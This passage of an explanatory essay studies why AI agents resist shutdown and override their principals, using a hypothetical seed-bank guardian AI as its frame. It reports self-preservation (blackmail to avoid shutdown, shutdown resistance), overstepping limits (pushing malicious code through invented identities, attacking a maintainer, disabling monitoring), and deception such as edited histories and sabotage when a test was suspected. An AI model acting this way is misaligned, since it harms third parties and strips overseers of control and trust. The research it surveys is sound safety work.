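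DeepMind's narrow explanation makes shutdown resistance look less like rebellion, but the same mechanism would be enough to lead a local protector, such as the seed bank's AI, to resist its technicians.

The last row of the table also has no counterpart at the seed bank, because protecting seeds is never finished, so a technician who switches the AI off will always interrupt its work. As in the third row, the owners can explicitly tell the AI that allowing shutdown takes priority over protecting the seeds, and that instruction worked in these tests.

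### Pressure on maintainers

An agent can also try to change a maintainer's mind. In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, as Thorstad recounts it, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues report that models from several companies took harmful actions in such scenarios, some involving corporate espionage and murder. Later training has greatly reduced the blackmail.

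The supervisor in this story was a maintainer in the same sense as the seed bank's technicians. In open-source software, a "maintainer" is instead someone who decides which changes a project accepts from the public and has no authority over the agents that submit them.

Two real incidents involved such maintainers. In one, a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to try to get the decision reversed. Lynch and colleagues cite this as a warning sign.

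The other incident happened in July 2026 at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave agents a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and some of the usual safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one run.

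In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included at least one such action. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The set-up also made misconduct more likely than usual. An error in some runs led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, and nobody had told it not to deceive people. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that the people were real.

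Each agent had a task to complete rather than something to protect, and a person with the right to say no was an obstacle. The AISI case still shows a weakness in the seed bank's target of "no unauthorized change", because the agent used invented people to try to get the approval it needed.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents doing routine coding work weakened the company's monitoring after taking ordinary instructions as permission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

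### Why the agents behaved this way

Literal obedience explains some of this behavior. In the server experiment, each agent was carrying out its user's instruction, and in DeepMind's tests, resistance disappeared once the instructions ranked shutdown first. But better instructions may not be enough to solve the problem for the seed bank's owners, because obedience doesn't explain every case. The agents in the fictional laboratory overrode the project lead's final decision, and GPT-5.5 went on to warn the investors after its user had told it to stop. In the ClashBench experiments, the wording of the instructions only partly determined what agents did.

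Training may instead have made agents too persistent. AISI attributes the incident partly to agents that keep looking for ways to complete a difficult task, including ways their operators never intended. Anderson (2026) similarly suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that as training becomes more aggressive, overeager agents may come into conflict over small mistakes, even when they are supposed to cooperate.

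The best evidence that training plays a role comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Anderson recounts that Claude began to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds after Anthropic introduced training meant to help it resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed this behavior to that training combined with training specific to business, and the behavior disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. Because it removed both at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

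An AI trained to protect a place by practicing against thousands of hostile visitors might treat a curator as hostile too. This is only a possibility, because the evidence comes from a business game in which the other players were rivals, not insiders. The owners could reduce the risk by including ordinary visits and legitimate shutdowns in the same training.

Some of the misconduct may be a kind of role-play. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail. Its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the scenario's emails as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

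The researchers found that changing Sonnet 4's training made it misbehave less often in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

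Kutasov and colleagues warn against judging a model by its behavior in situations like those it was trained on. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never failed it, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. An AI at the seed bank could likewise behave well during every kind of visit it was trained on, then misbehave when the owners decided to close the bank.

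A related problem is that agents may suspect a scenario is a test. In 12 of its 20 laboratory runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It intervened secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that the suspicion caused the sabotage. In DeepMind's shutdown test, Gemini 2.5 Pro questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle in a third of the episodes where it didn't comply.

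If the agents were role-playing, these results would be a poorer guide to how an agent acts in a situation it takes to be real. An agent prone to role-play still wouldn't be safe to put in charge of a building, because the seed bank's AI could mistake a technician's real visit for a scene in a thriller and lock the technician out.

Confusion about authority best fits the email case, where the agent damaged its owner's system because a non-owner told it to. Shapira and colleagues describe a general failure to represent who owns what and who may give orders. In the server experiment, the agents instead mistook colleagues with conflicting instructions for enemies. Anthropic found that they often stopped fighting once they recognized that the others were also following instructions. Agents may also treat one another as authorities. When a group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026,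 one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction played an important role.

The seed bank's owners could deal with much of this confusion by giving the AI a reliable list of who may do what. Such a list wouldn't have helped in the fictional laboratory, because the agents had read the project lead's decision and knew whose decision it was, yet intervened anyway in 100 runs. An aim that competes with the lead's authority explains those runs better than uncertainty about that authority does, although the researchers had planted the aim.

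### Comparing insiders with outsiders

None of these studies gave an agent one place to protect and compared how it treated insiders and outsiders who posed the same danger. The server experiment had no outsiders, the shutdown tests had nothing to protect, and the laboratory scenario had a protective aim but only insiders. The results therefore don't show whether agents tend to control insiders in particular or to remove any obstacle.

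A simulated seed bank could test whether an agent considers a person's right to enter. In every run, someone would leave the inner door open, exposing the seeds to the same risk. Researchers would vary only whether that person was a burglar, a curator or a technician, and record whether the agent closed the door afterward, gave a warning, or locked the person out. An agent that locked out burglars and curators equally often would be ignoring the right to enter.

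The researchers could then repeat the experiment with better and worse repair equipment. If the view that repair can replace control is right, agents should lock out fewer curators as the equipment improves. If the agents are merely persistent or role-playing, the equipment should make less difference. To distinguish reliably between lockout rates of 10% and 20%, they would need about 200 runs for each combination, ten times as many as Lynch and colleagues ran for each model.
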